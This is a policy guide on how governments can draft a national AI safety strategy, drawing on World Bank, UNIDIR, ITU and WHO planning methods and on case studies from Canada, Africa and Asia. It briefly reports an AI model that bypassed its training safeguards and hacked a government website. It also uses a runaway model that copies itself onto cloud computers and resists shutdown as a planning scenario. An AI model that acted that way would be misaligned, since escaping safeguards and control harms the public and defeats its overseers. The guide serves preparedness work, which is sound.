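# Drafting a National AI Safety Strategy with Stakeholder Meetings, Readiness Assessments and Tabletop Exercises

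## What a national AI safety strategy is

A national AI safety strategy is a government's plan for preventing, detecting and responding to severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It sets out who is responsible for what, with what resources and by when. The harms range from cyberattacks that knock out hospitals to permanently losing control of AI systems. To draft the plan, a government can meet with the companies, researchers and civil society groups concerned, assess what the country already has in place, and run tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a fictional crisis.

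Governments often have parts of a strategy before they have a whole one. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note that governments have so far founded AI safety institutes, pushed companies to publish safety frameworks, required reports of serious incidents, and updated their risk registers and incident-response plans. A state can do all of this and still handle a crisis badly. Mengesha and colleagues argue that it needs to know well in advance who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise.

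### The models a strategy has to deal with

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The definition has to be relative because AI capabilities are improving quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026), the doubling time had dropped below five months by February 2026, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. At five months per doubling, AI can complete tasks more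 than five times as long after a year, so a strategy that lists today's models by name will soon be out of date.

A dual-use model is one whose capabilities serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The clearest case is finding software flaws, where the same skill can help or harm depending on who finds the flaw first. In a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Britain's AI minister reported that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 participating departments (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Ten days later, governments and companies around the world were shutting down websites because AI models had uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, 2026).

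Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. At least for cyber, anyone may be able to run a model in about half a year that matches what developers keep behind their own controls today.

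Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is difficult or impossible. Less serious episodes have already happened. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. Whether such an episode counts as loss of control depends on whether anyone could still stop the system. The AI Security Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. They also said they were highly uncertain, in the passage that The Straits Times quoted in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

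An AI security institute (called an AI safety institute in some countries) is a government body that tests advanced models and advises the state. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists three functions for these institutes: evaluating AI systems, conducting foundational research, and sharing information among governments, companies, researchers and the public. Most are not regulators. The article contrasts them with the European Union's AI Office, which can request information from developers and apply sanctions under the EU's AI Act.

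The British institute has more than 100 technical specialists and tests the most powerful models before their release. Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent the previous weeks working with developers and the US government to keep this pre-release access. Other countries are still setting up their institutes. Germany decided to create one on 8 June 2026, and two months later *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) described its scope as unsettled.

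### What the strategy must contain

Mengesha and colleagues offer a scenario that works well as a checklist. Suppose an unreleased frontier model copies itself out of its developer's systems and onto rented cloud computers. If it happened today, who would detect it? Which agency would own the problem, whom would it need to consult, and what legal power would let it stop the model? A strategy should let an official answer those questions from the page, which takes six elements:

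1. The harms it covers, and therefore the ones it leaves to other plans.
2. The responsible bodies: who detects, who leads, who has to be in the room.
3. The powers those bodies hold, such as access to cloud providers or the right to order a shutdown.
4. The resources, meaning money and people with the right expertise.
5. The triggers that set a response in motion. They include escalation thresholds, conditions agreed in advance that move an incident to a higher level of response.
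6. The review dates, on which somebody has to check whether the rest still holds.

The list of harms is a political choice, and a government can make it narrow. Axios's *AI+ Government* (2026) described US policy in June as focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than broader AI safety, with voluntary cooperation from developers. A plan limited to cyber harms can still meet the definition if it has the other five elements. Triggers are harder to get right, because officials who disagree about where a threshold lies, or whether events have crossed it, can block each other when they need to act together. Mengesha and colleagues cite climate negotiations as an example.

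A strategy doesn't have to be a single document, though a single document makes gaps easier to see. Britain, for example, has spread its plans across several announcements and bodies. In the October statement, Narayan announced that officials were developing plans for what government should do when AI agents, systems that act on their own, cause serious harm. The Budget later that month put £40 million into a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to such incidents (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026). At the end of November, 10 Downing Street announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, chaired by the Prime Minister, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance already reported to the Prime Minister. A strategy would have to spell out how the unit, the committee and the taskforce divide the decisions. The response plan, where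 one would expect to find the triggers, was still being developed in October.

### Laws, company frameworks and emergency plans

An AI law creates duties and penalties. A strategy has no legal force, but it can settle matters that statutes handle badly, such as which team gets more staff next year. Drafting a strategy is also a good way for a government to find out which new powers it must ask its parliament to grant. For example, according to Narayan's statement, ministers were considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, could deal better with loss-of-control risks and near misses.

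A company's safety framework describes how a frontier developer plans to manage risks as it builds more capable models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and note that most such risk management initiatives remain voluntary. Each framework covers one company's models, and the company sets its own threshold for harm. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) reports that the framework requests evaluations for cyber, chemical and biological dangers but only research for nuclear and radiological ones.

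A state cannot set its threshold as high as OpenAI does. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and the Prime Minister cited evidence that AI had assisted it. The attack was presumably minor by OpenAI's definition, but a national strategy that offered the ministry nothing would be hard to defend.

An emergency plan sets out what officials should do once an incident is under way or imminent. China has gone furthest in fitting AI into its existing emergency planning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes how the authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and how TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has adopted for AI the four-stage framework that the country uses for disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents. A safety strategy needs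 to include a plan like this, cover work that makes incidents rarer, such as testing models before release, and provide funding for both.

### A hard case: Canada's growth strategy

The last related type of document is the general AI strategy, which sets out how a country will gain from AI through growth, skills and adoption. It is easy to distinguish from a safety strategy in principle, but many general strategies include a chapter on safety, and readers then have to decide whether that chapter amounts to a safety strategy of its own.

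*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), by the Government of Canada, is a fair test because it puts safety first. The first of its six pillars is about protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy. The table compares that pillar, and the promise of a review in the document's conclusion, with the six elements.

| Element | What the Canadian text offers |
|---|---|
| Harms covered | Deepfakes, disinformation, loss of privacy, online harm to children, biased algorithms; cyber and national security threats from advanced AI |
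| Responsible bodies | The Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Standards Council of Canada; otherwise mostly "Canada will" |
| Powers | New privacy and online safety laws, promised; for frontier companies, a promise to work with them |
| Resources | C$50 million for the institute |
| Triggers | None in Pillar 1 |
| Review dates | A promise to review and update, without a date |

That is about half a safety strategy, and it lacks the half that would matter in the runaway-model scenario. Pillar 1 doesn't mention loss of control, although the same government document cites a survey in which half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity.

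Canada's strategy gives AI adoption more money and clearer deadlines than it gives safety. *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (Global Government Forum, 2026) reports more than C$2 billion in spending on programmes for AI use and literacy, at least forty times the institute's C$50 million. A programme to help artists and other creators use AI also gets C$50 million. The strategy aims to raise business adoption from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034, and expects AI adoption to help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031, but it sets no target year for any action in Pillar 1.

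The Canadian government also gives a different reason for safety. It says protection comes first because people will not adopt what they do not trust. Australia's government reasons the same way. *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (GovTech Review, 2026) reported in July that the country's National AI Plan ties the benefits of AI to public confidence in its safety. This argument is respectable and may well secure a budget that safety would not get alone. But it directs attention to harms that put customers off, and few customers are put off by a low-probability catastrophe that nobody has yet experienced.

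So the Canadian document is a growth strategy with a safety chapter, though Canada may have response plans elsewhere, such as in its cyber security arrangements. Pillar 1 could become a safety strategy with a few more pages that name a lead agency for each severe harm, state what would activate that agency, and set a date for the first review.

### Thirteen African strategies

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) studied the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026. They judged the collection too small and too mixed for automated text analysis, so they read every document in full and coded it by hand. They coded the strategies on four dimensions: tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and risk, and depth of framework, meaning how specific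 a document is about institutions, monitoring and enforcement.

All 14 documents were rated "High" on development. On safety, two of the 13 countries were rated "High" (Nigeria and Morocco), four "Med-High", one "Medium" and six "Low". Five of the six strategies with low safety scores were still rated "Substantive" on institutional detail, so their drafters knew how to write a specific plan but applied that skill to other goals. Discussion of safety was overwhelmingly about near-term problems like disinformation, data privacy and biased algorithms. There was little in any of the documents about risks from increasingly capable frontier systems.

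I would not rely on any single country's rating. Iluobe and Selvan report no check of whether two coders working separately would have reached the same ratings. Their introduction says there are twelve countries, but their methods section has thirteen. In the text, they group Ethiopia with the countries focused on adoption, but their table rates its strategy "Med-High" for safety. The overall pattern is more reliable, since it would take a lot of miscoding to produce 14 identical scores on development and a wide spread on safety.

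The study also includes no dedicated safety strategies, so it cannot directly compare them with general AI strategies. It does support the conclusion that writing a general AI strategy, even a detailed one, does not reliably produce a safety strategy. The governments studied are the most engaged in Africa, where most states have no national AI strategy.

### What the three tools add to a draft

A government that starts from a growth strategy, or from nothing, can use the three tools to fill different gaps. Convening, which means bringing government, companies, researchers and civil society together for a stated purpose, yields views and sometimes commitments. Canada's consultation, which ran alongside a 28-member task force, drew views in more than 11,000 submissions. An example of a commitment would be a frontier developer's agreement to let the national institute test its models before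 release. A readiness assessment provides a baseline through a structured check of what the country has in place. In 2026 Britain ran one for emergencies in general, the National Capabilities Assessment, which covered all 23 of its national response capabilities. An exercise tests the draft strategy by having players in assigned roles use it in an unfolding scenario, and they may discover that two agencies each expected the other to make the decision. The results of one tool can also correct those of another. People in a meeting can agree that an agency will lead, an assessment can show that it has no staff for the job, and an exercise can reveal that it would have learned of the incident too late anyway.

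## The steps of national planning, and which of them carry over to AI

Governments already write national plans for dangers they can't fully predict, such as epidemics and cyberattacks. They appoint a team, take stock of what the country has, set goals, assign the work and review the results every few years. A government drafting an AI safety strategy can borrow these steps. The World Bank has written a version for AI in general, but it is meant for countries that want to benefit from AI. The plans for epidemics and cyberattacks also rest on assumptions that only partly hold for AI.

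### The World Bank's seven modules

*Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, 2025) guides policy makers through writing a national AI strategy. It draws on more than 30 existing strategies and is meant mainly for low- and middle-income countries. It divides the work into seven modules across three phases (prepare, design and launch), and estimates that governments usually need 8 to 10 months. The phases run in sequence, but modules within a phase can overlap.

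The work starts with "Get Set Up", in which the government picks a lead body and appoints a task force. The lead is often the ministry responsible for technology, though in Tunisia the ministry for industry, mines and energy did the early work. Countries have staffed the task force in three ways:

- **Internal team.** A dedicated team works only on the strategy, inside the lead body. Its members have the time to do the job and can see the whole of it.
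- **Hub-and-spoke.** A small central unit coordinates specialists from other ministries and universities, who draft their own sections part-time and keep their regular jobs. This costs less and brings in more of the government.
- **International partnership.** Foreign experts or organisations do some of the work. They bring knowledge the country lacks, but they may have no authority to give government bodies new duties, and local officials may learn less. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya advise governments that choose this model to keep the leadership in their own hands.

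Hub-and-spoke looks like the best fit for a safety strategy, because the people who would have to act in a crisis are spread across the interior ministry, the cyber agency and the health service. Its weakness is that part-time members will drop the AI work whenever their own ministry has an emergency. Whichever model a government picks, it should add emergency management, policing and intelligence to the handbook's list of useful skills, which includes data science, law, economics, education and communications.

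In "Map the Landscape", the task force surveys existing policies, lists stakeholders and reviews the country's connectivity, computing power, local data, skills, rules for responsible AI and support for innovation. UNESCO's readiness assessment, which about 50 countries have used, is one ready-made method for this review. The suggested questions about the government itself include what share of civil servants have fast internet at work and what share have basic AI literacy. Even from good answers, an official would learn very little about whether anyone could detect a runaway model. The table of stakeholders has similar gaps. It includes the central bank, the tax authority and the ministries for gender and space, but not the interior ministry or the emergency services.

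"Set the Direction" produces objectives, a mission and a vision. Rwanda's vision, for instance, is to become "a global center for AI research and innovation". Bjurman Bergman and Appaya ask drafters to account for risks in their objectives, such as inequality, the digital divide, youth unemployment and environmental damage.

In "Define the Focus", drafters choose priority sectors, collect promising uses of AI and group the work under five to eight pillars. World Bank staff found that 25 of 30 national strategies gave priority to healthcare and only 2 to IT and cybersecurity. Drafters also list the country's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. The threats Sri Lanka listed were all to the adoption of AI: skilled people leaving the country, scepticism about AI, and a lack of support from state institutions. The World Bank's template includes a question about cybersecurity risks,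 so a safety team could use the same exercise, but the threats it lists would have to be what AI might do to the country.

The most useful tool for a safety strategy comes in "Shape Actions". It is the policy gap analysis, which has five steps:

1. Take one pillar of the strategy and its objectives.
2. Find the existing policies or programmes that serve those objectives.
3. Note their intended outcomes, activities and timeline.
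4. Record what the country has achieved so far.
5. Work out what the government must add or change.

In the handbook's example, the objective is a workforce ready for AI. The country has an education policy from 2020, ranks 75th for AI in higher education, and needs a jointly funded programme of university courses and fellowships. The method works equally well when the objective is to stop a model that has copied itself onto rented cloud computers. The government might find that it has a law against computer misuse, but that nobody has ever applied it to a cloud provider. The gap would then be the lack of a power to make a provider suspend a customer within hours, and of an official on duty authorised to use it. Drafters then turn each gap into an action with a measurable target and a date, such as "Deploy AI systems in 10 government agencies by 2027".

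"Prepare for Implementation" gives every action a responsible body, an output, an indicator and a timeline. The list leaves out money, although Bjurman Bergman and Appaya mention resources elsewhere. The module also includes a results framework, a table that links each action to the changes it should bring about. In their sample framework, the government offers grants and tax incentives to small firms that adopt AI, counts the firms running pilots each year, and ultimately measures the share of all firms that offer AI-based services.

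A safety strategy is harder to score this way, because success means that serious incidents didn't happen. After a year without one, nobody can tell whether the strategy worked or the country was lucky. The framework therefore has to rely on intermediate results, such as how long it takes to reach a developer's duty engineer at night. Exercises are one of the few ways to measure these before a real crisis.

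The same module has a communications plan, with a table of misconceptions for governments to correct. One is that AI will quickly surpass human intelligence and become impossible to control. The suggested correction is that superintelligent AI is a theoretical concern and that current technologies are still far from it. It is fair to call such a strong claim unproven, but a government that ran this campaign would find it awkward to publish a plan for loss of control soon afterwards. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute were warning their Prime Minister about that risk in 2026.

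In "Adopt, Launch, and Adjust", the government formally adopts the strategy and monitors progress. It may carry out a full evaluation about halfway through. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya suggest writing regular reviews into the document, with a revision every three to five years.

None of the seven modules includes an emergency plan or an exercise. A more basic limitation, which the handbook acknowledges, is that AI policy is a young field without evidence-based best practices. The handbook compiles its steps from what governments have done, and it isn't yet known which steps lead to better results.

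### What UNIDIR adds for security and defence

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) found that most national AI policies leave out or barely touch on security and defence. Its *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* cover this subject, with 19 steps for developing and adopting a strategy and another 10 for implementing and reviewing it. Many of the steps are familiar from the World Bank, such as defining objectives, distributing roles, consulting, drafting and adopting. Others reflect the focus on security and defence, including assessing AI risks separately from other security risks, looking at the geopolitical situation, checking international law, and setting up a verification mechanism.

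They also decide whether to publish the strategy. Drafters of an AI safety strategy will face the same choice. A public list of weaknesses in hospital networks would help attackers, but companies can't prepare for thresholds and duties they have never seen. A sensible approach is to publish the roles, powers and thresholds and classify the vulnerabilities.

UNIDIR also fills the World Bank's largest gap. Its last chapter of topics for a strategy, on resilience and preparedness, covers an emergency response plan, a response team with assigned roles, the recording and analysis of incidents, and exercises and stress tests. But none of the 19 drafting steps is an exercise, so a state could follow them all and adopt a strategy that officials had read and commented on but never tried to use.

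The guidelines are also mostly about how a state can responsibly develop, buy and use AI in weapons, surveillance and policing, rather than about harm at home from a foreign company's civilian model. A government preparing for that kind of harm could follow the preparedness chapter as it stands, but its plan would also need to include the company.

### How countries plan for cyberattacks and epidemics

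The main guide to planning for cyberattacks is the *Guide to Developing a National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2025), from the World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. It is now in its third edition, and 37 organisations contributed to it, including INTERPOL and Microsoft. The number of countries with a national cybersecurity strategy rose from 76 in 2018, when the first edition came out, to about 127 in 2021 and 136 now. These figures show that countries can complete this kind of process, but not that the guide caused the increase or that the strategies prevented attacks.

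The cycle has six phases:

1. **Initiation.** The government appoints a lead authority, sets up a steering committee or similar body, and plans the drafting.
2. **Stocktaking and analysis.** The lead authority assesses the country's cybersecurity and the risks it faces.
3. **Funding and resource planning.** Officials fit the strategy into the national budget, turn actions into funded projects and make the commitments binding.
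4. **Production.** They draft the strategy, consult on it, get formal approval and publish it.
5. **Implementation.** An action plan sets out the initiatives, with staff, money, deadlines and measures of success.
6. **Monitoring and evaluation.** Depending on the results, the government adjusts the action plan or decides to write a new strategy.

A safety strategy needs all of the following practices from cyber planning. The biggest improvement on the AI handbook is a separate phase for funding, before anyone drafts the text. The ITU and World Bank also recommend that, where feasible, the lead authority be separate from the bodies that will carry out the strategy, so that it can be impartial. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya find that in AI planning, one ministry often both leads the work and carries out the strategy. Cyber planners also involve the owners and operators of critical infrastructure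 from the start, with suitable clearance for anyone who may handle sensitive material.

The cyber guide treats exercises much as UNIDIR's does. The ITU and World Bank want countries to hold national and international exercises as part of their incident response, but they don't make an exercise a step in the drafting cycle. They also leave out military and intelligence capabilities, which are often a state's best source of knowledge about an attacker.

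The World Health Organization (WHO) has a different sequence for epidemics. It builds on the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country to maintain the capacity to detect, report and respond to outbreaks. A country that volunteers for a Joint External Evaluation first scores itself, and a visiting team of international experts then reviews the evidence with its officials. Scores run from one (no capacity) to five (sustainable capacity). The government then writes a national action plan for health security to close the gaps, with costs and responsible bodies. Simulation exercises and reviews after real outbreaks test whether the capacity works in practice, and the government uses the results in its next plan.

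Two features of the health sequence would improve any AI safety strategy. Some of the people who judge the country's readiness work outside its government, and the exercise is a standard part of the sequence, so officials don't have to remember to add it. But the exercise usually comes after the government has written its plan. An AI safety team could get more out of the exercise by holding it while the plan is still easy to change.

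### Does the same cycle work for AI safety?

A government that borrows these cycles for AI safety is relying on an argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Planners can describe the hazard in advance.
2. The state can measure its own position.
3. The state commands the means of response.
4. The plan stays valid between reviews.
5. Therefore, a government can plan for AI safety with the cycle it already uses for cyberattacks and epidemics.

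**Describing the hazard.** Planners can describe some AI hazards well. To a hospital, a cyberattack carried out with AI looks much like any other, and the hospital needs the same backups and emergency staff. Loss of control is much harder to describe because the episodes so far have been limited, and developers often find out what a model can do only by testing it after training.

Public health planners already prepare for unknown threats. In 2018 WHO added "Disease X", a placeholder for a pathogen that nobody had yet identified, to its list of priority diseases. Whatever the next virus is, planners know they will need laboratories, protective equipment and a way to trace contacts. AI planners could similarly start from effects, such as hospitals going offline or a critical flaw in software that half the government uses, and leave the cause open.

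This reply works for limiting the damage but less well for stopping the source, because it depends on general measures that work against almost anything in the category. Isolating patients slows most infectious diseases, but no measure has a comparable record against a model that has copied itself onto computers in several countries, especially if the model can react to attempts to shut it down.

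**Measuring the state's position.** A government can count its specialists, read its own laws and check whether the phone numbers in its emergency plan still work. It has more trouble assessing the risks it faces, because most countries have nothing like the British institute's access to models before release.

Health ministries prepare for the next virus without measuring it, by measuring how quickly a laboratory can identify a sample. A government could do the same for AI by measuring how quickly it can patch its systems or notice an intrusion, and the institutes that have access can share their findings with those that don't. A country without its own testing institute can therefore still carry out a useful assessment, but it can't tell from its own figures whether its performance is good enough. A team that needs a month to patch a flaw is fast enough if attackers need two months to exploit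 it, but far too slow if a new model lets them do it in a day.

**Commanding the response.** In an epidemic, the state can close schools, open hospital wards and restrict travel. In a cyberattack, it depends on private companies that own much of the infrastructure, but they operate within the country and the government can regulate them. The only organisation able to switch off a frontier model may be a company under another country's laws, and nobody can withdraw the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

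For most countries, the premise that the state commands what it needs holds for protecting the people affected but fails for containing the model. A government can disconnect its own systems, give orders to cloud providers on its territory, and keep hospitals running on paper. Many countries also have workable plans even though they buy their vaccines from foreign companies and run their ministries on foreign software. But buying a vaccine late is different from being unable to stop the cause of the harm. A plan that assumes containment needs to specify whose cooperation it depends on and what officials will do if they don't get it.

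**Staying valid between reviews.** Under both the AI handbook and the cybersecurity guide, countries renew their strategies every three to five years. If the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete alone keeps doubling every five months, it will grow three- to fourfold during the 8 to 10 months it takes to draft the strategy, and nearly 150-fold in the three years before the earliest revision. Even at the older pace of one doubling every eight months, it would grow more than 20-fold in those three years. The trend may not last that long, but a government can't count on it stopping.

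The strongest reply is that some parts of a strategy go out of date faster than others. Which minister takes charge and which court can authorise a shutdown have little to do with the latest model. The ITU and World Bank already let governments adjust the action plan without reopening the strategy, and UNIDIR describes a strategy as "living", meaning that states refine it as they go instead of trying to perfect it the first time. So drafters could put the parts that date quickly, like lists of dangerous model capabilities, in an annex that officials update every few months.

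That solves most of the problem if the rest of the document is stable, but institutions have also been changing quickly. Malaysia set up an AI coordination unit under a roadmap for 2021 to 2025, then launched a National AI Office in December 2024, before the roadmap ended. Britain created its new incident unit and Cabinet committee within two months of each other. Scheduled reviews won't catch changes like these in time, so a safety strategy should also name events that trigger a review, such as the release of a model that crosses an agreed level of capability, or the loss of access to models before their release.

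The argument therefore supports using the old cycle, if reviews come much faster, to organise the government and limit damage, but not to contain a model. The table applies this to each step.

| Step | Does it carry over? | What an AI safety strategy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a lead body with a mandate from the top | Unchanged | The same authority to convene ministries and request information |
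| Analyse policy gaps | Unchanged | The same five steps, applied to severe harms |
| Secure funding before drafting | Unchanged | The cyber cycle's separate funding phase |
| Give each action an owner, an indicator and a date | Unchanged | The same, with a budget for each action |
| Choose the task force | With changes | Add emergency management, police, intelligence and cyber defence |
| Take stock of the country | With changes | Measure the speed of detection and response; get test results on models from other institutes |
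| Invite outside evaluators | With changes | Agree in advance who may see classified and commercial information |
| Track results | With changes | Use response times and exercise results, since a quiet year proves little |
| Run exercises | With changes | Hold one on the draft, before adoption, and repeat it |
| Review and renew | With changes | Update the technical annex every few months; add events that trigger a review |
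| Agree on testing and emergency contacts with frontier developers abroad | Missing | Access before release, and a named person who can restrict or stop a model |
| Plan for models that nobody can withdraw | Missing | Measures that protect likely targets, because recall is impossible |
| Tie government action to model capabilities | Missing | Agreed test results that oblige a named body to act before any harm occurs |

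## Bringing the stakeholders together

Officials can't write a safety strategy alone, because other people hold much of the information and authority they need. A frontier developer knows what its next model can do, a hospital's IT manager knows how long the wards can run on paper records, and a cloud provider decides how quickly it will suspend a customer. Before inviting any of them, a government has to decide what it wants from the meeting, since that determines who should come, when, and what they can safely say.

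### Four purposes of convening

In their World Bank handbook, Bjurman Bergman and Appaya give three purposes for engaging stakeholders: learning about real obstacles, getting feedback on the strategy as it develops, and gaining buy-in. For a safety strategy, it helps to split buy-in into commitments, such as a developer's agreement to testing, and legitimacy, such as citizens' acceptance of the strategy as fair, which doesn't commit them to do anything.

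| Purpose | Whom to invite | When | Attribution and confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information | People who see the problem at work, such as hospital IT staff, cloud security teams and AI researchers | Before drafting | No names in the notes; sensitive details stay with the drafting team |
| Test a draft | The people who would have to carry it out, plus critics with no stake in it | While the text is still easy to change | Comments on the record, with the drafters' replies; clearance for classified parts |
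| Win commitments | A few people with the authority to sign for their organisations | Once the draft states what it asks of each | Private talks, public results with names |
| Confer legitimacy | The general public, through an open call or random selection | Early enough to change the priorities | Everything public, including how officials used the input |

A bank's security chief won't describe an unpatched weakness in front of competitors or a regulator. Many policy meetings use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it or whom that person works for. The rule keeps the speaker anonymous, but participants can still repeat the description of the weakness, which is just as useful to an attacker without a name attached. Such details belong in a one-to-one interview.

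The same secrecy would defeat the purpose of a meeting meant to confer legitimacy. Relying on one event for several purposes is also risky, because each may require different people. An engineer who can explain a model's weaknesses, for example, usually has no authority to promise access to it.

Participants should also know how much influence they will have. The *Stakeholder engagement process activity booklet*, on the British government's website, distinguishes informing people from consulting them. Informing is one-way, while consulting means that people comment on topics chosen in advance and the organisers take their views into account. If a government has already settled its strategy, it is only informing people and should say so.

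### Mapping, interviews and workshops

The handbook's procedure starts with a stakeholder map, which is a prioritised list covering the public sector, companies, universities, civil society, international partners and the general public. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya suggest including at least ten local AI practitioners if possible. They also advise tracking invitations, attendance and participation so the team notices who is missing.

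A safety team can fill in its stakeholder map by walking through one incident, such as the runaway model, and listing everyone who would have to detect it, make decisions or act on the first day. The list would probably include the developer's security staff, the cloud provider, the cyber agency, a judge who can authorise a shutdown, and likely targets such as hospitals and banks.

Interviews come next. The interviewer explains the project and asks one or two broad questions, such as "Is our country ready for AI?", to gauge how much the person knows. The remaining questions focus on the person's own field. The interviewer presses for specifics, restates the answers to check them, and asks whom else to talk to. If the team wants to record an online interview, it asks permission and explains that it won't share the recording outside the project. For a safety strategy, I'd add a question like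 "Who could suspend a customer's account at three in the morning, and on whose order?" to find out whether anyone has that authority.

Many of the same people return later for a workshop. The handbook's sample agenda for a first workshop takes six hours, including lunch. An experienced outside facilitator, for example from a trusted civil society organisation, runs the workshop, with support from a technical expert if needed. Participants write their first answers on sticky notes, agree on criteria such as impact, feasibility and urgency, and then rank the ideas by those criteria. The facilitator keeps dominant participants from taking over and draws out quieter ones. Within a week, the organisers send everyone a summary, explain how they will use the input, and give a contact for further comments.

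This method suits a safety strategy well, but the sample agenda needs rewriting. Only one of its 14 discussion questions is about risks from AI, and most of the others are about the country's development goals and how AI could serve them. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya also want communication to be "positive and encouraging". That's reasonable for a workshop on a national vision, but a safety team needs people to admit problems, such as backups that have never worked, and should make clear that such news is welcome.

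### Two expert processes in Asia

AI Safety Asia, a non-profit, held six roundtables between September 2024 and March 2025. They became the basis of *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a report with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. According to the report, the roundtables drew more than 1,000 participants and about 30 panellists, with at least one expert representing each of 11 countries. Chua, Tham and Okolo combined the panellists' points with their own research into a profile of each country, then sent the profiles back to the panellists and revised them.

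The report ends with four recommendations for ASEAN, the regional association, and six for national governments. The roundtables didn't discuss these directly, so the thousand participants helped gather information but didn't test the draft. Their number is therefore weak evidence of how much support the recommendations have.

Chua and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses. Civil society panellists mostly analysed government policy and said little about their own work, possibly because officials were also on the panels. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore each had their own session, while the other eight countries shared three. Although the organisers had framed the whole series around existential risks versus a wider spectrum of risks, Chua and colleagues concluded that frontier and catastrophic risks were a major blind spot across the region. Their recommendations to address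 this include a common ASEAN position on managing catastrophic risk and national governance that covers frontier AI.

A conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries, is a better example of testing a draft. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes how a planning committee of eight experts wrote a consultation draft on priorities for AI safety research and sent it to all participants. The committee then revised the draft over several rounds of written and spoken feedback, aiming for points of broad consensus. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several Chinese research institutes, all speaking for themselves, not their employers.

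The committee probably made agreement easier by leaving AI policy research out of scope and by defining terms only for use in the document, without claiming that its definitions were better than others. The resulting document sorts research topics into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. It also identifies work that rivals might gain from sharing, such as carefully defined risk thresholds. A government could use the same method for the technical annex of its strategy, but it should expect less agreement on who may order a company to shut down its model. Personal endorsements from a company's researchers also don't commit the company.

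### Canada and the United States ask the public

Canada consulted the public on its AI strategy from 1 to 31 October 2025. It was the largest public consultation in the history of the innovation ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), over 11,300 respondents took part, and a task force from academia, industry, think tanks and NGOs delivered 32 reports. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news outlet, described the reports, which ran to nearly 350 pages, as a "fractured but urgent road map".

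*An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) reports a total of 64,600 responses to 26 questions. If each response answered one question, the average respondent answered fewer than six. ISED used AI models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to read the submissions and identify common themes. All four companies have a stake in the strategy, which is a good reason to have people check a sample by hand, though it doesn't mean the models sorted the answers unfairly.

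The summary of Canada's national AI strategy consultation came out in February 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026) lists safety-focused research, risk-based regulation and strong AI security frameworks among the main themes. The strategy that followed puts protection first, but it is hard to tell whether the consultation influenced that. Riehl (2026) points out in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* that the summary contains little of the data or method behind its broad recommendations. For example, it reports a strong emphasis on AI talent without making clear who held that view or how many people did.

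In the United States, the White House invited anyone to propose priorities for its AI Action Plan in February 2025, and it had received more than 10,000 comments by the mid-March deadline. The plan, published in July, includes testing frontier models for national security risks and preparing federal agencies for AI incidents, but it doesn't link these measures to particular comments.

The American confidentiality rules also limited what the government could learn. Submissions had to be fit for public release, without confidential business information, and the government could reuse them without attribution. These rules suit an open call, but a developer couldn't use its comment to disclose an unpublished weakness in its own model. A government that wants this information needs a separate, confidential channel.

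### A European proposal: one author with political authority

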